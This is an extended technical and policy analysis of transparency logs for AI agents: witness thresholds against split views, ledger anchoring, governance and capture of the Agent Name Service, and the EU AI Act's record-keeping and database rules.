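| Root | The hash of ABCD and EFGH | The hash of ABCD and EXGH |

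The supplier's inclusion proof is valid for the root in its checkpoint. The rival downloads all eight entries, recomputes the tree and gets the root in its own checkpoint. When new entries arrive, the log operator adds them to both trees. Every consistency proof passes because each supplier compares a new checkpoint only with its own earlier one. No valid consistency proof could link the two histories, but someone would need a checkpoint from each to request one.

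The log operator could also give the rival a checkpoint from before the promise. The old checkpoint is a true record of an earlier state, so this isn't a split view and every check passes. Readers therefore need a limit on the age of the checkpoints they accept.

A split view does less harm in an archive. Archive users usually want to prove that a document existed on a certain date, and a signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof still do that even if the log operator shows other readers a different history. The rival supplier, by contrast, relies on an entry being absent and acts immediately, as does a seller who ships goods after checking that nobody has revoked a $500,000 grant. If the second history comes to light a month later, the seller has evidence against the log operator but has already lost the goods to a thief.

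### Comparing checkpoints

If the two suppliers exchange checkpoints of the same size and the roots differ, they have two contradictory statements signed by the log operator, which anyone can check. If the sizes differ, the suppliers ask the log for a consistency proof between them, which it cannot supply if it has shown them conflicting histories. No answer is weaker evidence, since the log may be down.

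To detect the fraud, the rival needs only one honest contact who has seen the other history. But the two suppliers are competitors, and neither may know that the other reads the log. The log operator can also choose to deceive readers who are unlikely to compare histories. The rival would have to make the comparison and wait for a reply before buying its tooling, because exposing the fraud afterward would not save the money.

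### Using several independent logs

Chrome requires timestamps from at least two log operators, and agent logs could have a similar rule. If the supplier logs the promise with two operators and the rival reads both logs, the manufacturer has to bribe both operators. One honest operator is enough for a revocation or an exclusivity promise, if an entry in any log counts. Promises of limited stock still need one agreed order of entries.

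The SCITT architecture, described in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943) by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, lets an issuer register the same signed statement with several log services and attach all the receipts. However, a reader may check only one receipt, and each service may hold a different selection of statements. The rival is protected only if submitters and readers have agreed on the same logs, and it has to search each of them.

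### Witnesses and their arithmetic

A witness remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log and refuses to sign one that contradicts it. *The Agent Record*, the draft from the 1f916 registry, sets out the procedure:

1. The witness fetches the latest checkpoint and verifies the registry's signature.
2. It checks a consistency proof against the last checkpoint it saw itself.
3. If the proof passes, it countersigns the log's size and root.
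4. It publishes the countersignature somewhere the registry cannot write.

The witness doesn't have to read the entries, and the proofs are small, so the work is cheap.

Suppose there are 10 witnesses, and a reader accepts a checkpoint only if 7 of them have signed it. To get both suppliers to accept conflicting checkpoints, the log operator needs 7 signatures on each, or 14 in all. Since there are only 10 witnesses, at least 4 must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, so the log operator needs at least four witnesses that are dishonest or hacked. With n witnesses and k required signatures,

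witnesses that signed both checkpoints ≥ 2k − n.

If a log has ten witnesses and suppliers require only five signatures, the operator can show two suppliers different histories without any dishonest witnesses. The operator shows one history to five witnesses and the other to the remaining five. Each witness sees a log that grows properly, so all ten sign in good faith, and both suppliers accept what they see.

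| Signatures required, out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring more witnesses to sign each checkpoint makes fraud harder but outages more likely. If all 10 witnesses must sign, one witness's broken server stops everybody from accepting new checkpoints.

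The calculation assumes that both suppliers use the same list of witnesses. If each has a list of 10 and only 6 witnesses appear on both, there are 14 witnesses in total. Seven can then sign one checkpoint while the other seven sign the conflicting one. The witnesses must also be independent of one another, since a company that ran four of the ten could provide all four dishonest signatures.

### The witnesses of the 1f916 registry

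*The Agent Record* treats its own registry as untrusted and relies on witnesses to expose it. Software that checks an agent's record can report one of four results:

- "witnessed", if all the proofs pass and an independent witness chosen by the reader has countersigned the checkpoint;
- "consistent-unwitnessed", if the proofs pass with a registry key that the reader already had, but no such countersignature is present;
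- "unanchored", if every key came from the record being checked;
- "diverged", if a proof fails or a witness has refused the checkpoint.

A checkpoint needs only one countersignature to get the best result, "witnessed". If the supplier and its rival rely on the same honest witness, the registry can't get them to accept conflicting checkpoints. If they rely on different witnesses, the registry can show each witness a different history, and both suppliers will get "witnessed" even though no witness did anything wrong.

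The draft claims that a rewrite of the log is detectable unless every witness colludes. This is right for entries the witnesses have already covered, because each witness holds an old checkpoint that contradicts the new history. If the log shows different new entries to different readers, the split goes unnoticed until somebody compares the countersignatures published by different witnesses. The maintainer acknowledges that this protection is limited by how diverse the witnesses are. Requiring signatures from several witnesses on a common list would be safer.

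For the countersignatures to help, the reader has to check five things:

- The keys of the witnesses came from somewhere other than the log. If a witness changes its key, the draft recommends that both the old and the new key sign the change, so that somebody who can edit the list of witnesses cannot slip in a key of their own.
- The countersignatures cover the same size and root that the inclusion proof leads to.
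- Each witness had seen an earlier checkpoint. On its first visit, a witness has nothing to compare, so its signature shows only that the registry signed the checkpoint. A registry could bring about a first visit by renaming its log.
- The record is not a refusal. A refusal repeats the size and root of the checkpoint that the witness rejected, and looks much like a countersignature except that nobody has signed it.
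- The checkpoint is recent.

The rules on first visits and refusals exist because independent reviewers found that the project's own software got them wrong. The age of a countersigned log state is still a weak point, because the text that a witness signs contains the size and root but no date. The registry could sign an old size and root again with a new date and attach the old countersignatures. A reader who looks up the witness's latest published countersignature would notice that the log had since grown.

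The registry issues a checkpoint every five minutes, and its witnesses also run every five minutes. If the two schedules are independent, a new entry waits up to ten minutes for a countersignature, and about five on average. An agent that wants to buy brackets within seconds has to wait or rely on the registry's signature alone. A log could shorten the delay by sending each new checkpoint to its witnesses immediately.

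Developers of agent logs don't need to write witness software from scratch. Sigsum, a project that runs logs of digital signatures, distributes tools for running a witness, which can now load a central list of logs to watch. The project's example list is for testing.

### Anchoring checkpoints on a public ledger

A log operator can also publish its checkpoints on a blockchain or a similar ledger, where every reader should find the same ones. The Agent Name Service (ANS) plans to do this through HCS-27, a draft standard by Connor Snitker of GoDaddy. HCS-27 uses Hedera, a public ledger where anyone can open a "topic", which is a stream of messages that the ledger orders and timestamps.

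In Snitker's *HCS-27 Standard*, each message gives the log's name, size and root, along with the previous message's size and root. Readers must reject a message if the log has shrunk or if the earlier values don't match the last accepted message. A log's operator therefore can't get two roots accepted for the same place in a topic. Most messages fit within the 1,024-byte limit, so one every five minutes would add less than 0.3 MB a day to the ledger.

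To use the topic, the rival takes the checkpoint it was given, waits for the next one on the ledger, and requests a consistency proof between the two from the log. If the ledger's checkpoint is for the history that includes the promise, the log cannot produce the proof, which exposes the fraud.

This works only if the rival knows the right topic, because a dishonest log operator could open a second topic for its second history. Snitker warns of conflicting streams and advises auditors to fix on one topic for each log. The rival also has to check which Hedera account paid for the message, since outsiders may be able to write to the topic. Finally, it needs the consistency proof itself, because the log operator fills in the "earlier" values, which identify the previous root but don't prove that the new tree contains the old one.

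Readers normally read a copy of the ledger from a "mirror node". A reader who queries only one mirror node depends on it to pass on the messages faithfully, but can easily query a second.

The standard lets the log operator choose the interval between messages and gives five minutes as an example. At that rate, the rival would wait up to five minutes for protection. If it bought its tooling in the meantime, it would be trusting the log operator.

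Bitcoin could serve as the ledger instead. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft in the IETF's repository, describes how to use it to prove when a SCITT record existed. A new Bitcoin block appears about every ten minutes, so the wait would be longer. A proof of time alone doesn't prevent a split view, because the log operator could record the roots of both histories. Readers would need a rule, like the one for HCS-27 topics, specifying where to find the only root they should accept.

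### Whether ANS's log is anchored yet

In Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *ANS, Agents & Consensus*, a recorded meetup, Snitker said that with a log alone, readers still have to trust whoever runs it, and that HCS-27 solves this problem. It is unclear whether readers can use HCS-27 yet, because the standard is still a draft and gives no number for a live topic. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-27*, the documentation from the consortium that publishes the standard, offers a Go library for publishing and checking the messages, but no TypeScript library yet.

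GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the registry and log, shipped with signed checkpoints, receipts and a checking program. Its June list of features includes neither HCS-27 nor witnesses. According to the project, anyone can verify an agent's state without trusting the log operator "beyond the advertised verifier keys". That exception matters because an operator with the signing key can sign two histories.

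The members of Hedera's council, mostly large companies, have run the nodes that agree on the ledger's contents, so readers would rely on that group as well as GoDaddy.

Even with anchoring, a client could pass the Gold check without looking at the ledger, because the check relies on the log's own signature. A log operator could show one client a history in which a revoked agent is still active, and the client would accept it. Snitker also makes the comparison with the ledger optional.

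### Collusion between the registrar and the log operator

Courtney and colleagues argue that the parts of ANS check one another. A hacker who controls only the log, for example, can't invent registrations, because the registration authority has to sign them. They admit that this fails if the registration authority and the log operator collude. They also note that one organisation may run both, as GoDaddy does, so an intruder with access to both systems could defeat the checks alone.

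Anchoring, which they name as the main remedy, solves only part of the problem. Suppose the intruder registers a false agent at purchasing.buyer.example and logs it. The new root goes to the ledger, and every reader sees the same false entry. The intruder can't backdate the entry or later remove it without leaving evidence, and the manufacturer can find it if it checks the log. In the meantime, a payment agent that runs the Gold check will accept the entry.

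The draft's second remedy is for an agent to register with one organisation and for another to log the event. A false registration would then require a dishonest registrar, and a split view would require a dishonest log operator. The draft lists a system with several registrars as future work.

### What SCITT requires of a log

RFC 9943, which describes the SCITT architecture, requires the data structure a service uses to provide "non-equivocation", meaning that everyone with access sees the same statements in the same order. Birkholz and colleagues leave the choice of structure, and the review of its security, outside the document. A service has to supply inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional and the architecture doesn't call for witnesses. Emirdag, whose draft would have an independent custodian log agents' material actions, makes a stronger claim, writing that SCITT's non-equivocation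 property guarantees that nobody can show two readers different versions of the same chain of records.

Their threat model also allows for a dishonest service. According to it, the proofs let honest parties detect a service that gives conflicting accounts, so someone has to compare those accounts. A log that shows two histories would violate the standard, but the standard alone would not prevent this.

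Emirdag's own design makes a split view harder because the agent operator signs the numbered chain of records. A custodian acting alone can't replace or drop a record in the middle of the chain, though it can hide the most recent ones. It can show two complete histories only if the operator signs two versions of the same record. Emirdag assumes that the custodian is honest.

Comparing histories is harder because Emirdag's log isn't public. An insurer and a manufacturer might receive different versions of the same purchase and never see each other's. Witnesses could help without reading any payments, because a record's header contains enough information to follow the chain.

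### Entries that never reach the log

If the supplier never logs the exclusivity promise, the rival will not find it there, even if all ten witnesses are honest. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can withhold statements, and advise readers to accept only statements with a receipt from a service they trust. This is the same remedy as for unlogged side deals.

The log operator could also refuse the entry. *The Agent Record* recommends that the registry return a signed receipt when it accepts an entry. If the entry then fails to appear under a later checkpoint, the supplier can publish the receipt as evidence, much as a certificate issuer can publish a signed timestamp if the log never adds the certificate it promised to include. If the registry refuses to give a receipt, the supplier has no such evidence.

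## Who would run the logs, and the risk of capture

Capture means that a log operator, or whoever controls it, sets admission, price, rules or visibility to serve its own interests while all the proofs still verify. For example, a registry can refuse an entry, and every proof will still pass because the entry never enters the tree. Capture doesn't require a split view, so witnesses can't catch it.

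Suppose a large bracket maker buys the company that runs the most widely used log of agents, along with its registry and search service. The supplier from the earlier examples would then depend on a competitor's log to register its sales agent.

| What the new owner does | What readers find in the log |
|---|---|
| Leaves the supplier's application "under review" for months | Nothing |
| Lists its own agents first in search results | The same entries as before |
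| Charges competitors $10 for each registration | Perhaps fewer entries from small firms |
| Registers its business partners' agents without proper checks | Valid entries that look like all the others |
| Closes the log | Nothing, unless somebody kept a copy |
| Revokes the supplier's agent on a government's order | A valid revocation, perhaps with no reason given |

The Agent Name Service (ANS) requires a new $10 registration for every change to an agent's software, so a supplier that updated its agent daily would pay $3,650 a year.

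A log operator can't delete an entry without breaking the log's consistency proofs, so it would obey a government's order by adding a revocation. Governments already act against domain names in a similar way. In 2012, US authorities seized bodog.com, a gambling site registered through a Canadian company. They needed only a court order to Verisign, the American company that runs .com. An ANS name contains a domain, so the same kind of order could disable an agent no matter which log held its entries.

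### Who runs the certificate logs

In 2025, the log operators on Chrome's list included Google, Cloudflare and four certificate issuers: DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. Two small firms, Geomys and IPng Networks, joined the list that year with logs of the cheaper static type.

Issuers don't normally pay to submit certificates, so the log operators bear the cost. Those that are issuers themselves need enough logs running because Chrome rejects certificates without timestamps from two log operators. Google needs working logs for Chrome's rule, and Cloudflare needs them because it obtains certificates for its customers' sites. Some operators also get money from competitors. For example, Sectigo paid a large part of the cost when Let's Encrypt opened its first log in 2019.

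DigiCert and Sectigo compete for customers, yet each can use the other's logs. DigiCert would gain little by refusing Sectigo's certificates, because Sectigo could send them to another log and lose nothing. Apple also requires the logs it approves to accept every issuer its software trusts. A log operator that broke such rules could lose its place on the browser makers' lists, and issuers would then have no use for its log.

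This arrangement makes browser makers the more valuable target for capture. Google runs logs and decides which logs Chrome accepts, although it no longer requires a timestamp from one of its own logs.

Certificate logs are also easier to close than agent logs would be. Most accept only certificates that expire within a set period, so they can shut down after that period without affecting any valid certificate. An agent log could be needed for many years, since a manufacturer might have to prove in 2036 that a supplier made a promise in 2026.

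### Candidates for running an agent log

| Candidate | Why it might pay for a log | How it could abuse the log |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | It sells names to agent operators | Favour agents whose names it sold |
| AI laboratory | It wants other firms to accept its agents | Delay competitors' registrations |
| Cloud company | It hosts agents and their tools | Make logging harder for agents hosted elsewhere |
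| Payment company | It loses money or customers to fraud | Require the use of its own payment service |
| Foundation | Its members want a shared service | Favour the members that pay most |
| State | It can use public money and require logging by law | Delist its critics' agents |
| Blockchain council | It earns a fee for each message | Raise the fee or vote to exclude somebody |

AI laboratories are poor candidates for running logs of actions, because the entries might be evidence against their own agents. They have less of a conflict of interest in running logs of identities, because they mostly want their agents to be recognised.

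Cloud and payment companies can log agents' actions and also refuse to serve the agents. If one company did both, nobody outside it could punish a misbehaving log by refusing to rely on it. Separate payment networks that accepted each other's logs would reduce this risk.

A foundation has no agents of its own to favour, but its money and technical staff usually come from companies that have them. A state can fund a log for decades and give firms a right to appeal its refusals. Foreign firms may still distrust a state-run log, and they have no say in choosing the government that runs it.

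Blockchains spread the decision among several organisations, but those organisations can act together, as the companies that run Hyperliquid did when they voted to close the JELLY market.

### GoDaddy's three seats

The current example is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2026. The ANS steering committee now develops the specification in the open, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), a summary that GoDaddy reposted.

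It's FOSS reports that the committee starts with five seats and that GoDaddy employees hold three of them. The other two members are Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, who wrote the April draft with GoDaddy's Scott Courtney and others, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online, which has worked with GoDaddy on publishing ANS checkpoints. If a simple majority decides, GoDaddy can win any vote on its own for now.

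The charter requires an election within 12 months, and no company may hold half the seats or more after that. GoDaddy could then hold at most two seats on a committee of five, or three on a committee of seven, and in either case would need one other member's vote for a majority. On a committee of six, it could hold at most two seats and would need two other votes.

The risk of capture also depends heavily on who votes. If the voters are the people who contribute code, a company that employs most of the developers could choose many of the other members too. The cap is based on employer, so it doesn't stop a company from electing its business partners.

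The current committee might be able to change the charter before the election. Charters of Linux Foundation projects like ANS commonly allow amendments by two-thirds of the committee, with the foundation's approval. If ANS's charter has this clause, GoDaddy's three members would need the vote of one of the other two members, since two-thirds of five rounds up to four.

Other projects have spread power more widely from the start. The governance rules of A2A, the protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, initially gave each listed founding organisation one seat. The ANS charter does provide for open meetings and visible decisions, so outsiders should at least be able to see how GoDaddy uses its majority.

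### Governing the specification and running the service

The steering committee decides the content of the ANS documents. That doesn't give it control over whom GoDaddy's registry admits, what it charges or when it closes, since GoDaddy would own the registry even if it were outvoted on the committee.

Courtney says in a press release by GoDaddy and Hashgraph Online (HOL) that the Agent Name Service (ANS) has run in production since November 2025. When GoDaddy opened the registration interface to the public that month, developers needed a GoDaddy key to use it (GoDaddy, 2025). The ANS home page offers software for running a registration authority and a log on one's own computer, but it names no production service. The project's announcements identify only one public production service, which is GoDaddy's.

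Courtney and colleagues let any organisation run a registration authority or a log, and the software is open source. But a new authority would sign identity certificates through its own private issuer, and other agents would reject them until they had installed that issuer's root certificate. The ANS software kit initially installs only the root of the authority that starts the system. In a later phase, it would fetch a bundle of roots for all "compliant" authorities from a federation registry.

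Whoever keeps that registry will have much the same power as a browser maker has through its list of accepted logs. Courtney and colleagues propose a governing body like the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules. A rule there needs support from two-thirds of the voting issuers and a majority of the voting browser makers, so issuers can't lower the standards by themselves. An ANS forum could give the same protection to merchants and others who rely on the entries. The draft leaves this for future work, along with name allocation, fees and control of root certificates.

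GoDaddy also has commercial reasons to favour some agents over those of its competitors. In December 2025, it opened a marketplace with a curated set of agents (GoDaddy, 2025). One of them suggested business names and checked whether matching domains were available, which is useful to GoDaddy because it sells domains. GoDaddy also enrolled 20 agents built from online shops that it hosts. None of this shows that it has turned away or demoted a competitor's agent.

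The scoring plan creates another conflict of interest. In the design document *Agent Name Service*, an agent gets a higher identity score if its server certificate names a verified organisation, and higher scores bring better placement in search results. GoDaddy sells such certificates, so it could profit from this rule, though the rule also has a good security reason. The design limits the danger by letting anyone read the log and publish rival scores and search results.

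The Linux Foundation promised in June that ANS would work "without relying on proprietary registries or centralized control". The protocol allows for that, but the service will depend largely on GoDaddy until other registration authorities open and clients accept them.

### Hedera and Hiero

The planned checkpoints on the Hedera ledger would bring in a second group of organisations, Hedera's council, which sets the ledger's rules and prices. In 2025 the council announced that the price of a message would rise from $0.0001 to $0.0008 in January 2026. For a log that sends one message every five minutes, the annual bill would rise from about $10.50 to $84. The log operators had no say in the increase, though it is too small to threaten any log.

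Hiero, another project hosted by the Linux Foundation, maintains the software on which Hedera runs. Kantor sits on its technical steering committee as well as on ANS's, according to Hiero's published list of members. He is also president of Hashgraph Online, which publishes the checkpoint standard. ANS's committee may have to decide whether to require Hedera or to accept other ledgers and ordinary witnesses. Kantor has an evident interest in that decision, and the committee would do well to record that interest.

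Hedera advertises the work with GoDaddy as a change from "trust the operator" to "verify it yourself". This is fair for the log's history, which readers could check against the ledger, but they could not use the ledger to find out about refused applications. Snitker's standard also keeps the entries and proofs off the ledger, and leaves the rules on naming, disputes and issuance to others. If GoDaddy closed its log, Hedera would still hold a series of 32-byte roots, but nobody could recover the list of agents from them.

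### Separating the registrar from the log

Having different organisations run the registration authority and the log helps protect the log's history, but it does little for a refused applicant, because a refused application never reaches the log.

Refusals need their own rules, which could require the authority to accept every applicant that meets published conditions and to answer each application within a fixed time, with either a registration or a signed refusal that gives the reason. The supplier could then publish an unfair refusal or take it to an arbitrator. Without a deadline, the authority could avoid issuing a refusal by keeping the supplier waiting. The ANS draft sets a target median processing time of under 120 seconds, so a six-week delay would look suspicious, but the draft sets no penalty for it.

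The Linux Foundation could enforce such rules if it holds the ANS trademark, as it usually does for its projects. It could reserve the name for services that accept all qualified applicants. One of its sister organisations, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, already reserves the "Certified Kubernetes" mark for products that pass its tests. GoDaddy could still run its service on other terms, but only under a different name.

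Revocations need a recorded reason too. Each entry could show whether the agent's owner, a court or the authority itself initiated the revocation. If a government forbids the authority to disclose this, the authority could at least use a general code for a legal order.

### Leaving a captured log

The threat of losing customers restrains a log operator only if customers can leave. An agent keeps the same domain under any authority, so a reputation service could connect its old record with its new one. But in the ANS draft, the identifiers for the agent, its owner and its previous version have meaning only within the authority that issued them. A supplier that switched would also need a new identity certificate and have to point its DNS records to the new log.

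Buyers would then also have to accept the new log. If three-quarters of them relied only on the captured log, the supplier would lose most of its automated customers by leaving, and paying the $10 fee might be cheaper.

Mirrors, which are complete copies run by other organisations, protect the history if a log closes. Suppose a million agents each register a new version every week and each entry takes 2,000 bytes. A year of entries would be

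1,000,000 × 52 × 2,000 bytes = 104 billion bytes, or 104 GB,

which fits on an ordinary laptop. A successor could load the copied entries, sign the tree with its own key and supply consistency proofs from the old log's checkpoints. Readers could then confirm that the new log had continued the old one unchanged.

A commitment log is harder to leave because promises about the same stock have to be in one log. The log operator has a small monopoly on recording promises about the brackets in the supplier's warehouse until they are sold. The supplier can choose another log for the next batch if its buyers agree.

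### Paying for the log and overseeing it

Certificate logs can run without fees because their operators have other reasons to maintain them. An agent log whose sponsor loses interest might close or raise its prices. Suppose a log costs $500,000 a year and lists a million agents. A flat annual fee of 50 cents per agent would cover the cost without charging more for frequent updates, and the log would not depend on one large donor. The fee would need a cap or a regulator, since a log with no competitors could raise it.

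Domain names offer some experience with this problem. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates them worldwide, renewed the contracts for .biz, .info and .org in 2019 without price controls. Users who have built a business on a name can't easily move when its price goes up. The registrar Namecheap challenged the decision. A panel ruled on the challenge in December 2022, and in 2023 ICANN's board ordered an economist's advice on the market power of .info and .org, according to board papers from ICANN (2024).

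Ownership of a log can also change. In late 2019, the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for more than $1.1 billion. ICANN refused consent in April 2020, after California's attorney general objected. An agent log would need somebody with a similar veto, because otherwise a buyer could drop its promises about fair admission.

Oversight is weaker if the log operator chooses its own overseers. GoDaddy's registry business runs the .us domain, which has an advisory council of stakeholders. Under GoDaddy Registry's *usTLD Stakeholder Charter* (2021), the company chooses the council's first members from people who respond to a public call, and it fills later vacancies. The charter aims for a variety of views, but a member who criticises the company depends on it alone for reappointment.

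Under a plan from Agent Community, a group that wants to set up a .agent domain, the community would propose rules on eligibility, safety and disputes, within ICANN's requirements, and a separate registrar would carry them out. The plan depends on ICANN's approval. The group is also less open on governance than on other topics. Anyone can join its public discussions on identity and security, but it asks people to request a place in the one on governance.

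### One public body or competing logs

A single public log has several advantages. The rival supplier checking for the manufacturer's exclusivity promise would have one place to search, and a missing entry would be some evidence that no promise had been made. All promises about the same brackets would be recorded in a single order. A law could require the public body running the log to admit everyone who qualifies, explain its refusals, keep its records for decades and answer to a court. The Land Registry in England and Wales works largely on these terms, and few people would prefer several competing registers of home ownership.

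Several registration authorities could also compete by lowering their standards. A fraudster needs only one careless authority, just as the intruder at DigiNotar needed only one weak certificate issuer. This argument applies more to the authorities that vouch for agents than to the logs, which only record what the authorities have signed.

Infoblox and GoDaddy (2026) argue that no single company or small group of vendors, registries or platforms should control how agents are named, discovered or verified. Infoblox, a network company, develops the DNS-AID format. Its executive Wei Chen compares a central directory with the early internet's list of computers, which one organisation maintained until DNS replaced it. Courtney similarly says in the Linux Foundation's announcement of DNS-AID that web infrastructure works "because no single operator owns it".

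DNS is a mixed example of competition. Thousands of companies sell names and run servers, but they work within shared rules, and single organizations still control some decisions. ICANN coordinates the one official root, and each ending such as .com has a single registry.

For agent identities, a similar mixture seems better than either extreme. Several companies could run the logs under common admission rules, and a body independent of them could decide which logs and registration authorities to recognize. Merchants would then need to search only the recognized logs, and a supplier refused by one log could apply to another. All commitments about a particular stock would still need to go in the same log.

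The independent body would have a small budget and a great deal of power, so governments and companies would try to influence it. Its best protection may be a narrow task. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke .ru, the domain for Russian websites. ICANN declined within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working for everyone. An operator controlled by a government at war would have found it much harder to refuse.

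## The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties and public database

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires the European Commission to maintain a public database of "high-risk" systems. The Act separately requires those systems to log events as they operate. The public database doesn't record what the systems do, and only the companies involved and the authorities can read the logs that do.

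The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the full text with the changes marked.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate class for AI agents. A system is high-risk if it falls under Annex I or Annex III. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, if the product's safety depends on the AI and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and border control.

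The manufacturer's purchasing agent falls outside both, because neither annex covers buying brackets. This would be true even if its spending limit were $50 million and no human checked its orders.

But if the manufacturer uses the same agent to rank job applicants, Annex III covers that use. Because the manufacturer has changed the purpose of a general-purpose system, it goes from being only a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system, to being the "provider", the party with the duties of a system's maker. The software firm that built the agent is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the manufacturer comply unless it had clearly stated that nobody was to turn its agent into a high-risk system.

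A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task such as renaming applicants' files. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants almost always involves profiling.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists "Agentic AI" among its technology codes. Organisations that assess AI systems use these codes to state which kinds of system they are competent to examine, so the code doesn't make an agent high-risk. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even final guidelines would not be binding, though authorities would probably follow them.

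### Event logs that the companies keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, which must cover its interaction with other AI systems where that is relevant;
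- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The provider of an agent that ranks applicants has to work out which events are relevant.

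Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute. If a manufacturer's hiring agent rejects an applicant in January and she brings a discrimination claim in September, the log may be gone. The manufacturer could argue that it kept the log for the legal minimum, and she would have to argue that hiring calls for a longer period. The technical documentation would still exist, because providers must keep it for ten years, but it describes how the system works, not what it did with her application.

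The words "under their control" leave another gap. If the ranking agent runs on the software firm's servers, the manufacturer is the provider but may not control the logs, and the firm, which does control them, may be neither provider nor deployer. The Act requires the two to settle technical access in a written agreement, which a careful manufacturer would use to secure access to the logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns in a guide to Article 12 that leaving logging to a supplier is risky because a system often outlives the contract.

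Authorities can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request and must treat them as confidential. National authorities do most of the supervision, but the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions, supervises systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The AI Office would therefore normally request the logs of an AI laboratory's own agent.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require logs to be tamper-evident, and they do not mention hashes, signatures or outside copies. A provider could alter an entry before handing the log over, and an authority without an earlier copy could not detect the change.

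Other rules in the Act help a little:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't protect the logs from the provider.
- After a serious incident, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities. The rule concerns the system and doesn't mention its logs.
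- A company that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. This deters falsification only if somebody can detect it.

A technical standard could give providers more detailed guidance on logging. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. International standards bodies have been drafting a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. But the Omnibus cites delays in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until a harmonised standard covers logging, providers have only Article 12's general wording to work from.

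### What the public database contains

Articles 49 and 71 set up the database, and Annex VIII lists what goes into it.

| Who registers | What they enter | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an Annex III system | Contact details, the system's name, purpose, inputs and basic logic, its status, any certificate, the countries where it is available, and instructions for use | Anyone |
| Provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, the exemption it relies on, and the system's status | Anyone |
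| Public authority that uses an Annex III system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on people's rights and data | Anyone |
| Any of these, for biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control in those policy areas | A shorter version of the entry | The Commission and certain national authorities |

The shorter version omits the system's inputs and logic, any certificate, and the assessment summaries. Authorities with access to the restricted section therefore learn less from an entry about a border-control system than the public learns from one about a hiring system.

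AI in Annex I products doesn't have to be registered in the public database, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register either, so a job applicant could look up a ranking system but not find out which companies use it.

### What the Omnibus changed

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 12 but postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

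Systems already on the market by those dates, and new copies of the same type and model, don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A ranking agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether agents that receive frequent updates must comply will depend largely on which updates count as significant design changes.

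The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as the bracket supplier's metal presses, out of the main regime. The Commission must write matching requirements, including the duty to keep logs, into the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, it can limit the AI Act's logging rules where product law gives equal protection.

Providers that judge their system not to be high-risk still have to register it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty. Parliament and the national governments kept it but removed two fields from the registration entry: the list of countries and the short summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk. Readers of the database can see which exemption a provider claims but not its reasons. The provider still has to document its assessment, and authorities can ask for it. Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted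 fields.

The database isn't open yet. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026), a Euractiv article, reported that the Commission wouldn't establish it until the second half of 2027. The European Commission's welcome page, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, already calls the site the official database, but that doesn't mean companies can register there. The page is marked "POC", probably for "proof of concept".

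The delay makes it unclear when the duty to register began. The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties, but not the section that contains Article 49. As Henning points out, companies may therefore have had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database did not exist. A provider could answer that it has nothing to register until December 2027, when the rules for classifying a system as high-risk begin to apply.

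### The four roles, compared with Certificate Transparency

| | Website certificates | The Act's event logs | The Act's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | The issuer | None, because the logs stay with the provider or deployer | The provider, and public authorities for their own use |
| Enforcer | Browsers, which reject unlogged certificates | Authorities, which can impose fines afterwards | Public authorities, which must not use an unregistered high-risk system |
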